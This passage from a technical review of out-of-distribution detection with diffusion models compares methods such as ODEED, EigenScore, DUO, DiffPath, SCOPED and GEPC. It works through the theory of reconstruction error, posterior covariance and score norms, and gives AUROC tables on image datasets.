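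| Other region, Germany | 0.863 | 0.796 | 0.412 | 0.543 | 0.936 |
| Other region, Louisiana | 0.335 | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.683 | 0.809 |

ODEED gives the best results on both flood tasks but is poor at recognising a new region. LPIPS works better than squared error for post-flood images, which look different as a whole, but worse for visible floods, which affect only part of an image. The best noise level also varies, and Le Bellier and Audebert tuned it on held-out data. A user would therefore need to know roughly what kind of anomaly to expect.

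The post-flood task includes images in which no flood is visible. The detector may be responding to season, light or camera conditions on the later date, which would still count as a success in the table.

Le Bellier and Audebert also tested each region's model on the other region. On the post-flood task in Louisiana, ODEED with LPIPS scored 0.945 with the Louisiana model and 0.946 with the German one. In Germany it scored 0.879 with the German model and 0.840 with the Louisiana one. Errors were higher under the model from the other region, so a user would have to reset the threshold, but the ranking hardly changed. This is useful for finding floods in a region without training data. It also means that the score mostly reflects something other than whether an image resembles the model's training region, since the German model ranked Louisiana's images just as well without having trained on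 any of them.

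## Theory and tests of when reconstruction error ranks images the wrong way

On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, squared reconstruction error fails in the same way as likelihood. A model may reconstruct an image badly because it has learned nothing like it, or because the image is hard for any model to denoise. SVHN's house numbers are unfamiliar to a model trained on CIFAR-10, but they are easier to denoise than CIFAR-10's photographs. Javid and colleagues separate the two effects exactly for an ideal denoiser, then measure both in trained networks.

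### Splitting the error gap

The output of an ideal denoiser, the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, depends on the data distribution, so let $D_p$ be the ideal denoiser for ID data and $D_q$ the one for OOD data. A detector has only an approximation to $D_p$ and applies it to every image. Its error on an OOD image $\mathbf{x}_0$ is

$$\mathbf{x}_0 - D_p(\mathbf{x}_t) = \big(\mathbf{x}_0 - D_q(\mathbf{x}_t)\big) + \big(D_q(\mathbf{x}_t) - D_p(\mathbf{x}_t)\big)$$

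The first bracket averages to zero over the clean OOD images that could have produced $\mathbf{x}_t$, so the cross term disappears when one squares both sides and takes the average. What remains is the squared error that $D_q$ itself would make, plus the squared distance between the outputs of the two denoisers. Tweedie's formula converts that distance into a difference between scores. Subtracting the average ID error then gives

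$$\Delta(t) = \underbrace{V_q(t) - V_p(t)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_t^4}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big\|\nabla \log p_t - \nabla \log q_t\big\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

$\Delta(t)$ is the average OOD error minus the average ID error at noise level $t$, so it must be positive for detection to work. $V_p(t)$ and $V_q(t)$ are the average errors of $D_p$ on ID images and of $D_q$ on OOD images. Each measures how hard a dataset is for a denoiser made for it. The distributions of noisy ID and noisy OOD images are $p_t$ and $q_t$, and the average in the last term is over noisy OOD images.

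The mismatch is a squared distance, so it is never negative, but the difference in difficulty can have either sign. Reconstruction error therefore ranks the two datasets the wrong way on average exactly when the OOD images are easier to denoise than the in-distribution images by more than the mismatch.

Shoushtari and colleagues argued in *EigenScore* that an ID denoiser's average error must be larger on OOD images than on ID images. Their proof shows that, on OOD images, the OOD denoiser $D_q$ does at least as well as the ID denoiser $D_p$. This establishes that the mismatch is nonnegative, but it does not compare a single denoiser's errors on ID and OOD images.

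### A reversal in one dimension

Suppose the ID data consist of two equally likely points, +1 and −1, and every OOD input is 0. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to get a noisy value $y$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $y$ came from +1 and not −1 are $e^{2y/s^2}$, so the ideal ID denoiser returns

$$D_p(y) = \tanh(y/s^2)$$

For the OOD point, the squared error is $\tanh^2(y/s^2)$, since the clean value is 0. For ID data, the expected squared error equals the average of the posterior variance, $1 - \tanh^2(y/s^2)$, which measures the spread of the clean values that could have produced $y$. Averaging over the noise gives the figures below. The posterior variances assume, as the ID denoiser does, that the clean value was +1 or −1, even when it was 0.

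| Noise standard deviation | ID error | OOD error | ID posterior variance | OOD posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.899 | 0.092 | 0.899 | 0.908 |
| 0.3 | 0.0013 | 0.769 | 0.0013 | 0.231 |

With a noise standard deviation of 3, a noisy input carries little information about which ID point it came from, so the denoiser's outputs stay near 0. A noisy value of 3, for example, gives an output of only 0.32. The reconstruction error is therefore small for the OOD point and large for both ID points. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a noisy value of 0.3 gives an output of 0.997. The denoiser then recovers the ID points almost perfectly and moves most noisy copies of the OOD point close to +1 or −1.

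An ideal OOD denoiser would always return 0 and make no error, so $V_q$ is 0 and the difference in difficulty is minus the ID error. At high noise the gap is −0.899 + 0.092 = −0.807. At low noise it is −0.0013 + 0.769 ≈ 0.768. The ID and OOD errors are equal at a noise standard deviation of about 0.95, close to the distance between the OOD point and each ID point.

At the highest noise levels, the input carries no information about the original image, so the ideal denoiser returns the mean of the ID data. Javid and colleagues show that $\Delta(t)$ then approaches the total variance of the OOD data, minus that of the ID data, plus the squared distance between the two means. This limit doesn't depend on any learned structure, so an OOD dataset whose images vary little and lie near the average ID image will have a lower error than the ID data, whatever the images show.

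Lowering the noise does not always correct the ranking. If the ID and OOD data are Gaussians with the same mean and the OOD data vary less in every direction, OOD inputs have the lower error at every noise level. The earlier example of a Gaussian with half the spread is one such case, and likelihood also ranked it the wrong way.

### What the denoiser's Jacobian measures

In the one-dimensional example, posterior variance is higher for the OOD point at both noise levels, even where the error is much lower. A detector can compute it without knowing the clean image, because it depends on how strongly the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. The matrix of these responses is the Jacobian, and for an ideal denoiser

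$$\text{Cov}[\mathbf{x}_0 \mid \mathbf{x}_t] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\frac{\partial D_p(\mathbf{x}_t)}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}$$

The left side is the posterior covariance, which measures how much the possible clean images vary in each direction. If two very different clean images are about equally plausible, nudging the noisy image towards one of them shifts the average a long way, so the Jacobian is large in that direction. If only one clean image is plausible, the nudge hardly changes the average. The formula holds in the example, where the derivative of $\tanh(y/s^2)$ is $(1-\tanh^2(y/s^2))/s^2$, and multiplying it by $s^2$ gives the posterior variance.

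Javid and colleagues extend the example to many dimensions with a two-sheet model. ID data lie on two parallel sheets a distance $\omega$ apart, and OOD data lie on the plane midway between them. Both vary in the same way along the sheets, so only the direction across the sheets affects the comparison. Javid and colleagues prove that reconstruction error ranks OOD data below ID data when the noise is large enough relative to $\omega$, and above ID data when the noise is small enough. The total posterior variance is higher on average for OOD data than for ID data at every noise level between the two extremes.

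The covariance result holds because the denoiser is most uncertain halfway between the sheets, where noisy OOD inputs fall more often than noisy ID inputs. It also holds for the sum of the covariance's $K$ largest eigenvalues, which are the variances in the denoiser's $K$ most uncertain directions, if the $K$th largest variance along the sheets is below $\omega^2/4$. Otherwise the sum never includes the uncertainty about which sheet the clean image lies on. The advantage also fades at high noise, as the 0.908 and 0.899 in the table suggest.

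Covariance works here because the OOD data lie between the ID sheets. If the OOD point in the one-dimensional example moves from 0 to 2, covariance ranks the OOD and ID points the wrong way. The posterior becomes more concentrated on +1, and with a noise standard deviation of 1 the average posterior variance is about 0.19 for the OOD point and 0.45 for the ID points. Reconstruction error still ranks them correctly at every noise level, because the denoiser never returns a value above 1, so its error on the OOD point always exceeds 1. For Gaussian ID data, covariance cannot separate OOD from ID inputs at all, because the Jacobian is the same for every input.

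The benefit was smaller than the theorem suggests in Javid and colleagues' tests on artificial mixtures of two or four Gaussians in 16 dimensions. They computed the ideal denoiser exactly, so network error did not affect the results. In four-component mixtures, giving each component more directions of variation lowered the AUROC of reconstruction error from about 0.61 to 0.30, while that of the covariance score stayed near 0.72.

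### EigenScore

*EigenScore* uses the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance as a detection score. Computing the whole Jacobian is expensive. Even its diagonal, which gives a variance for each pixel value but no covariances, takes 3,072 Jacobian-vector products for a 32×32 colour image, as *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) notes. Shoushtari and colleagues therefore use a method from Manor and Michaeli (2023), *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, which finds the most uncertain directions with ordinary passes through the network:

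1. Add noise to the test image and choose a few random directions, usually three.
2. Move the noisy image a small step forwards and backwards along each direction, denoise both versions, and divide the difference by the distance between them. This approximates the Jacobian times that direction.
3. Make the resulting vectors perpendicular to one another and of unit length, then use them as the new directions. Repeating this turns them towards the directions of largest response.
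4. Multiply the length of each final response by the noise variance to estimate an eigenvalue, and add up the eigenvalues.

The detector repeats this for 20 noise samples at each chosen noise level, standardises the results using ID images, and sums them over levels. With five levels and three directions, each round of step 3 takes 600 network evaluations. Javid and colleagues give a total of about 7,000 evaluations per image.

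In an ablation with fixed settings, the method averaged 0.834 over 12 dataset pairs, compared with 0.652 for squared error. Using one eigenvalue did slightly better than using three, at 0.840. Shoushtari and colleagues interpret the comparison with squared error as evidence for keeping the leading directions instead of summing the uncertainty over all directions. However, squared error equals total posterior variance only on average over ID images. In the one-dimensional example, the OOD point has an error of 0.092 and a posterior variance of 0.908. The ablation therefore changes both the quantity measured and the number of directions included.

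The choice of noise levels matters more than the number of eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the AUROC was 0.778 with five levels, 0.703 with seven and 0.627 with ten. For their main results, Shoushtari and colleagues chose the levels separately for each pair of datasets, using 500 ID and 500 OOD validation images. They used level 150 alone for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and levels 450 and 500 for CIFAR-100 vs CelebA. The latter choice raised the AUROC from 0.448 to 0.700, but making it required OOD examples.

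They explain the weakness of high noise levels with a lemma that every eigenvalue of the posterior covariance approaches the noise variance. This cannot hold for data with finite variance, because the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the ID data as the noise grows, and that covariance is fixed. In the one-dimensional example, the noise variance is 9 at the higher level, but the posterior variance is only about 0.9. Javid and colleagues prove the correct limit, which also supports avoiding high noise, because the posterior covariance becomes the same for every input.

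### DUO

Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a different measure of sensitivity. Their detector, DUO, measures how an intermediate layer of the denoiser responds to small changes in the noisy image. It steps forwards and backwards along 32 random directions and collects the changes in the layer's values as the rows of a matrix. The sensitivity score is the sum of the matrix's three largest squared singular values, which measures the strength of the three dominant responses. DUO does not refine its directions iteratively, and it uses one noise sample per noise level. Measuring sensitivity at three levels takes 192 evaluations, and measuring reconstruction error at five levels brings the total to 197.

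DUO uses an intermediate layer because later layers may weaken or cancel that layer's responses. The choice of layer matters, and DUO makes it without OOD data. It compares 500 ID images with copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or flipped upside down, then selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates the originals from the copies. The best layer separated them with an average AUROC of 0.87 for the CIFAR-10 model, but only 0.69 for the SVHN model.

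DUO then selects the three noise levels, out of five candidates, at which sensitivity varies least among ID images relative to its mean. After standardising both scores on ID data, it computes

$$S = \gamma\, z_R + (1-\gamma)\, z_J$$

where $z_R$ is reconstruction error and $z_J$ is sensitivity. The weight $\gamma$ comes from a formula that would give the best separation of ID and OOD means if one knew how far each score shifts on OOD data. DUO substitutes the shifts that the turned and flipped images produce. This gives reconstruction error a weight of 0.21 in the CIFAR-10 model, 0.32 in the CIFAR-100 model, 0.44 in the SVHN model and 0.51 in the CelebA model.

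The table separates the contributions of the two scores.

| Pair | Reconstruction error | Feature sensitivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
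| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

Sensitivity ranks SVHN correctly under both CIFAR models, where reconstruction error fails badly. It also scores 0.861 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, so it does not just flag simple images. Reconstruction error does better when SVHN is the in-distribution dataset, and only it works on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA. The two scores therefore fail on different dataset pairs, as in the one-dimensional example.

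Combining them can also hurt performance. Rotated and flipped CIFAR-100 images have slightly higher reconstruction errors than the originals, so DUO gives that error a positive weight. But SVHN images have much lower errors, so including the error lowers performance by 0.06 on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN. On CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, the weight is too small for DUO to make much use of the better score.

Replacing the three largest responses with the sum of all 32 lowered the combined average from 0.897 to 0.862. This is cleaner evidence for focusing on the leading directions than the *EigenScore* ablation, because both versions use the same measured quantity.

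### Testing the decomposition on the reversed pairs

Reconstruction error failed most severely on two pairs, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and CIFAR-100 vs SVHN. To test the decomposition, Javid and colleagues also used a denoiser trained on SVHN, which a detector would not have in practice. They estimated the difference in difficulty by comparing this denoiser's error on SVHN with each CIFAR denoiser's error on its own dataset. They estimated the mismatch by giving the same noisy SVHN images to the SVHN and CIFAR denoisers and measuring the squared distance between their outputs.

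For both pairs, a denoiser trained on SVHN had lower error on SVHN than a denoiser trained on CIFAR had on CIFAR images. The CIFAR denoisers had higher error on SVHN than the SVHN denoiser did, but this increase offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage, depending on the pair and noise level. SVHN therefore still had lower error than the CIFAR images under the CIFAR denoisers.

This also explains why SVHN can have a lower denoising loss than CIFAR-10 at every noise level, as in Goodier and Campbell's curves for the CIFAR-10 model. In the two-sheet model, low noise restores the correct ranking because the ideal denoiser moves OOD inputs onto an ID sheet. A network trained on photographs evidently removes much of the noise from a slightly noisy house number and leaves the number recognisable, rather than turning it into a photograph.

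### From ideal denoisers to trained networks

The decomposition is exact only for ideal denoisers, but it describes the average errors of these trained networks well. The sum of the two estimated terms was within 1.3% of the observed gap at the lower noise levels and within 8.3% at all levels tested. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the cross term in the derivation may not be zero for a network that is only approximately ideal.

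The covariance theorem is harder to apply to trained networks because it concerns the denoiser's derivatives, and a network can predict accurately on ID data while having the wrong derivatives elsewhere. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) derives that an ideal denoiser's Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, but ordinary training on squared error enforces neither property. In the one-dimensional example with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, only about 1% of noisy ID inputs fall within 0.3 of the midpoint, compared with 68% of noisy OOD inputs. Training therefore provides very little information about the denoiser's slope near the midpoint, where it matters most for detection.

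Javid and colleagues construct such a failure in the two-sheet model by flattening the denoiser's output near the midplane. When the sheets are far apart relative to the noise, this barely increases the denoiser's error on ID data, but it makes the output less sensitive on average to OOD inputs than to ID inputs. An earlier feature in the same denoiser, the estimated probability that an input came from one sheet, still gives the correct order.

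Their trained networks show a similar difference between layers. At noise level 100, the output of the CIFAR models was either about as sensitive to SVHN as to ID images or less so, while the best intermediate layers were more sensitive to SVHN. The theorem's ordering therefore may not hold at the output of a trained network. *EigenScore* could still work on these pairs, because it searches for the strongest directions, whereas this test used 32 random ones.

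The support for DUO's sensitivity score is mainly experimental, because no theorem identifies a suitable intermediate layer and the identity between Jacobian and covariance applies only to the output. When Javid and colleagues used images from one auxiliary OOD dataset to choose the layer and noise levels, the average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920. On CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, where the auxiliary images also came from CelebA, the AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.769.

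## Experiments on score norms and noising paths

A diffusion model's denoiser also estimates the score, so a detector can measure the length of the score, the score norm, without computing a likelihood or a reconstruction error. For a density $p$, the norm is

$$\|\nabla \log p(\mathbf{x})\| = \frac{\|\nabla p(\mathbf{x})\|}{p(\mathbf{x})}$$

An image can have a small score norm even if the model would rarely generate it. The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density, so a low density should make the norm large. But the gradient is close to zero at a local peak of the density and wherever the density is flat, which makes the norm small there.

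### Why one noise level is not enough

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional density. Most of the data lie near 10, a sparse region surrounds 30, and a small peak sits at 50. Adding noise blurs the density, so the score at each point reflects more distant data. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough to give points near 30 a large score towards the main group. Points at the small peak still have scores near zero when the standard deviation is 10, and the main group affects them only when it reaches 20. But at that level, the points near 30 have about the same score norms as the ID data.

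An OOD point can also stand out because its score norm is too small. In the earlier example with ID data at +1 and −1 and an OOD point at 0, the pulls of the two ID points cancel at 0, so the score there is zero at every noise level. At the ID points, the score is practically zero when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, but its norm is about 0.10 when the standard deviation is 3. The norm therefore separates the OOD point from the ID points only at the higher noise level.

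### Multiscale score matching

Mahmood and colleagues therefore record the norm at ten noise levels and learn which combinations are usual. They train a score network, an early relative of the DDPM, on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, adding noise with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. To score an image, they pass it through the network once per level without adding noise. They then scale each of the ten norms by its noise level and collect them in a vector.

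A second, much smaller model then learns where the vectors of the ID training images lie. Mahmood and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians, a normalizing flow and the distance to the nearest ID vectors. Each can reject a norm for being too small as well as too large.

| Model of the ID vectors | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST vs MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.826 |
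| Normalizing flow | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.821 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.693 |

The method separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN whichever of the two it is trained on, so it does more than flag simple images. It is weaker when trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. At the lowest noise level, the model gives handwritten digits about the same score norms as clothing, and the other nine levels only partly separate the two. Nearest neighbours are the best choice for detecting SVHN and the worst for detecting MNIST, which a designer without OOD examples could not know.

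Ten noise levels worked best in a test with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. Performance was worse with only the highest level, with only three levels, or with a maximum noise above 1.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, all three auxiliary models gave an AUROC of 0.999 or higher against three collections of resized photographs. Image content alone seems unlikely to explain these results, because Heng and colleagues measured only 0.615 for the same method on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. The detector may have recognised traces of resizing, which can make an AUROC nearly perfect.

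A test on brain scans used a more gradual shift. The ID scans came from children aged 9 to 11, and the OOD scans from younger children. With the Gaussian mixture, the AUROC was 0.999 at age one, 0.997 at age two, 0.961 at age four and 0.950 at age six. The younger children took part in a different research project, so differences in scanning may have made detection easier. Those differences alone would not explain why the AUROC falls as the children get closer in age to the ID group. Later work uses score norms to locate abnormalities within a scan.

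### Estimating how noisy an input looks

*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a predicted noise level as the detection score. Its method, diffusion time estimation, adds noise of random strength to ID data and trains a network to predict that strength from the noisy result. At test time, the network receives the unaltered input. It should predict almost no noise for an ID input and a lot for an anomaly, because an anomaly lies away from the training data, as a heavily noised training example does. The method doesn't need to remove any noise to compute the score.

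A simple case shows what this prediction measures. Suppose there is a single training example and the input lies at distance $r$ from it in $D$ dimensions. If Gaussian noise had moved the example to the input, the most likely noise variance would be

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{r^2}{D}$$

An image that differs from the example by 0.1 per pixel value (root mean square) thus looks like that example with noise of standard deviation 0.1. With many examples, the nearest ones matter most. The version of the method without a neural network computes the probable noise levels directly from an input's distances to all the training points. Diffusion time estimation is therefore close to a nearest-neighbour detector, but uses a network to avoid searching the training set.

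Livernoche and colleagues tested it on ADBench, a benchmark of mostly tabular datasets on subjects such as fraud, hepatitis and wine. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes the method's detection performance as strong but the computation it requires as a barrier to large-scale or real-time use. Results on tables give little evidence about separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, where the difficulty comes from the structure of images.

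### Following an image along a noising path

Heng and colleagues' own detector, DiffPath, measures the path an image takes to noise. It starts from the image and follows the probability-flow ODE forwards, usually in ten steps, without adding random noise. The ODE becomes simple if one divides the noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and measures progress by the ratio of noise to signal:

$$\frac{d\bar{\mathbf{x}}}{d\gamma} = \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

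The length of the predicted noise, which is the score norm times $\sigma_t$, is the speed at which the image moves. The change in predicted noise from one step to the next measures how sharply the path bends, and it takes no extra network evaluations to compute because the detector has already made both predictions.

The simplest version of DiffPath, DiffPath-1D, squares these changes, adds them up over the path and takes the square root. It then fits a smooth density to the results for ID training images and treats an input as OOD if its result is unusually high or low. With a model trained on ImageNet, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN was 0.965 for the bending of the path and 0.856 for its speed.

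### The theorem and the method

Heng and colleagues motivate these measurements with a theorem adapted from work by Song and colleagues. Let $\phi_0$ and $\psi_0$ be two data distributions, and $\phi_t$ and $\psi_t$ the same distributions at noise level $t$. In terms of scores, the relation is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\phi_0\|\psi_0) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T g(t)^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi_t}\big\|\nabla\log\phi_t - \nabla\log\psi_t\big\|^2 dt + D_{\text{KL}}(\phi_T\|\psi_T)$$

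The last term is zero if both distributions end as the same pure noise. Two datasets with a larger Kullback–Leibler divergence must therefore have scores that differ more at some point during noising.

DiffPath does not measure this difference, because the formula needs the ideal score function of each dataset and DiffPath uses a single network, often trained on neither. Heng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires knowledge of both distributions. They justify using a single network by observing that models trained on ImageNet or CelebA map images from other datasets to something close to Gaussian noise, although traces of the image sometimes remain.

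The theorem also concerns the norm of the difference between two scores, which can be large even when the scores have equal norms. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two Gaussians in $D$ dimensions with the same variance $\sigma^2$ but different means. Each has an average squared score norm of $D/\sigma^2$ on its own data, however far apart the means are, while the divergence between the two distributions grows with that distance.

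DiffPath-1D has a related weakness with photographic negatives, scoring 0.500 at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives. When pixel values are scaled to run from −1 to 1, reversing every sign turns a photograph into its negative. The path of the negative is close to a mirror image of the original path, with the same speed and bending.

DiffPath-6D solves this with six numbers per image. Three are sums, over the whole path, of the first, second and third powers of every value of the predicted noise, and the other three are the same sums for the changes in predicted noise. A mixture of Gaussians models the six numbers for ID images. Odd powers keep the sign of each value, so a photograph and its negative no longer match, and the AUROC rises to 0.994.

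The six-number vector does better than the single number on average, but not on every pair of datasets. Over the twelve pairs that Heng and colleagues used for likelihood, the ImageNet model averaged 0.806 with one number and 0.850 with six, and the CelebA model averaged 0.822 and 0.931. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the single number did better with both models, scoring 0.965 against 0.856 with the ImageNet model and 0.956 against 0.910 with the CelebA model. *SCOPED* also objects that DiffPath's settings come from trying different values on the OOD benchmarks, which would favour DiffPath in comparisons.

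Using more steps to follow the ODE path more accurately does not improve detection. The CelebA model's average was 0.929 with five steps, 0.931 with ten and 0.910 with fifty. Its result on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 fell from 0.955 with five steps to 0.853 with fifty. The useful signal therefore cannot depend on following the exact path closely, and some of it may come from the errors introduced by using few steps.

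### Curvature, symmetry and a hundred reference images

Like DiffPath-6D, three later detectors use a few numbers computed from a single diffusion model, but the numbers differ. The table compares all four detectors, each with a model trained on CelebA. The average covers nine pairs, in which the ID dataset is CIFAR-10, SVHN or CelebA and the OOD dataset is either another of these three or CIFAR-100.

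| Pair | DiffPath-6D | SCOPED | GEPC | Few-shot detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.910 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.590 | 0.477 | 0.554 | 0.547 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.880 | 0.973 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Average of nine pairs | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.933 |

SCOPED divides the squared score norm by the curvature of the log-density, meaning the sum of its second derivatives with the sign reversed:

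$$T(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\|\nabla\log p(\mathbf{x})\|^2}{-\nabla^2\log p(\mathbf{x})}$$

Averaged over data from $p$, the numerator and denominator are equal, so typical inputs should have a ratio near 1. For a Gaussian centred at zero with variance $\sigma^2$, the ratio is $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2/(D\sigma^2)$. In 3,072 dimensions, it stays within a few hundredths of 1 for nearly all ID inputs. Inputs from a Gaussian with half the standard deviation have a ratio of about 0.25, so the detector easily catches them, whereas likelihood and reconstruction error both wrongly rank them as more in-distribution than the ID inputs. For non-Gaussian distributions, only the averages have to match, and *SCOPED* presents it as a hypothesis that a single typical input has a ratio near 1.

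The ratio behaved as expected on recordings of a simulated humanoid robot. When a diffusion model was trained on either standing or walking, the ratios were close to 1 for recordings of that task and higher and more scattered for the other. On images, the usual ratio varies between datasets and noise levels, so the detector fits a density to the ratios of ID images at a very low and a moderate noise level, and keeps the more anomalous result. In total, it needs two network evaluations and two Jacobian–vector products, each of which takes about as much compute as another evaluation.

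GEPC tests whether the score respects simple symmetries. If flipping an image does not change its probability, flipping the image should simply flip its score. The detector flips, rotates or slightly shifts a noisy image, computes the score, undoes the transformation and compares the result with the score of the untransformed image:

$$R(\mathbf{x}_t, g) = \big\|\,g^{-1}\mathbf{s}_\theta(g\,\mathbf{x}_t, t) - \mathbf{s}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t)\big\|^2$$

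Here $g$ is the transformation and $\mathbf{s}_\theta$ the estimated score. The detector divides this mismatch by the strength of the score and averages it over seven transformations, one of which leaves the image unchanged. It usually does so at two noise levels, for 16 evaluations in total. It picks the levels where the mismatch varies least relative to its mean across ID images.

This rule for choosing levels uses no OOD data, but the number of levels still matters. With equal weights, going from one level to four lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.871 to 0.758 and raised it on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA from 0.933 to 0.999.

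The mismatch has a value at every pixel, so it can also be shown as a map. Rouzoumka and colleagues applied a model trained on photographs of scenes to radar images of the sea, with open water as ID and ships as OOD, and the maps highlighted ships and their wakes. The AUROC was 0.853 when ships and water came from the same radar dataset. It was 1.000 when the ships came from another dataset, but differences between the datasets could have made that comparison easier. The 0.853 is doubtful because the same row of results lists a false-alarm rate of zero with 95% of targets detected, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95.

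*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the few-shot detector, which adds the same random noise to an image at ten strengths and computes two numbers. "Path energy" is the total squared length of the predicted noise, and "dynamics energy" is the total squared change in the predicted noise between neighbouring strengths. The detection score is a smoothed distance from this pair of numbers to the pairs for 80 to 150 in-distribution images, with the nearest images counting most.

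Li and colleagues report an average of 0.937 over all twelve pairs, slightly above the 0.931 of DiffPath-6D, which used full training sets. Each image is represented by only two numbers, so it is plausible that a few reference images are enough. But these images are chosen to cover the ID data well, which requires a larger pool. Choosing them this way is not essential, since random choice only lowered the average from 0.878 to 0.868 in a test with a simpler distance and just CIFAR-10 and SVHN as ID datasets.

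The exact figures are less certain because the main results and the discussion differ. For CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the figure is 0.951 in the main results and 0.881 in the discussion. For CIFAR-10 vs Textures, the two figures are 0.883 and 0.954.

The evidence for the title's claim of geometry over density is also weak. On the same six features and four pairs of datasets, a Gaussian mixture averaged 0.839, nearest neighbours 0.837 and Mahalanobis distance 0.845. The proposed distance reached 0.869, but with two features instead of six. The choice of features made a larger difference in another test, where the two squared quantities averaged 0.908, all six DiffPath-style features 0.874, and the two first-power sums only 0.606.

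### One model for datasets it never saw

Heng and colleagues changed the diffusion model's training set to test how much DiffPath-6D depends on what the model has learned. For each row of the table, a single diffusion model scored every pair of datasets, and only the small density model on top used the ID dataset.

| Diffusion model trained on | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | Average of 12 pairs |
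|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.484 | 0.604 | 0.961 | 0.719 | 0.853 |
| SVHN | 0.742 | 0.482 | 0.579 | 0.991 | 0.706 | 0.838 |
| CelebA | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 0.939 | 0.998 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.580 | 0.943 | 0.807 | 0.850 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.338 | 0.426 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.577 | 0.501 |

Training is clearly necessary, since the untrained network's average of 0.501 is about what guessing would give. Its results on individual pairs range from 0.31 to 0.69, so some differences between datasets evidently affect its output, but they don't reliably make the OOD images look unusual.

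The model's training data matters much less, except on pairs that include CelebA's faces. On the six pairs without CelebA, the four trained models average between 0.857 and 0.888. On the other six, the CelebA model averages 0.979 and the CIFAR-10 model 0.818. The CelebA model's lead in the table therefore comes entirely from pairs that include its own training images. It is also the only model that separates CIFAR-10 from CelebA when CelebA is the OOD data. Training on the OOD images helps there, although one would expect it to hurt if the detector worked by finding images unfamiliar to the diffusion model.

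GEPC gives more direct evidence. Its theory predicts small mismatches for images like those the model trained on and larger ones for images far from them. But treating a large mismatch as a sign of OOD data, without fitting a density to ID images, gave an AUROC of 0.136 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and less than 0.001 on all three pairs with CelebA as the ID dataset. Under a model trained on faces, faces had the largest mismatches, which makes sense because an upright face is not symmetric under rotation or upside-down flips. Scoring the same measurements with a density fitted only to ID images raised the AUROCs to 0.840 and more than 0.999.

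Li and colleagues similarly argue that OOD images should have higher path and dynamics energy than ID images, because the score is unreliable on them, but they measured the opposite. Under the CelebA model, path energy averaged 5.62 for CelebA, 4.21 for CIFAR-10 and 3.87 for SVHN, and dynamics energy followed the same order. A property of ideal denoisers may explain why faces have the highest energy. On the model's training distribution, the average squared length of the predicted noise and the average squared denoising error add up to the number of dimensions, so images that the model denoises accurately have high path energy.

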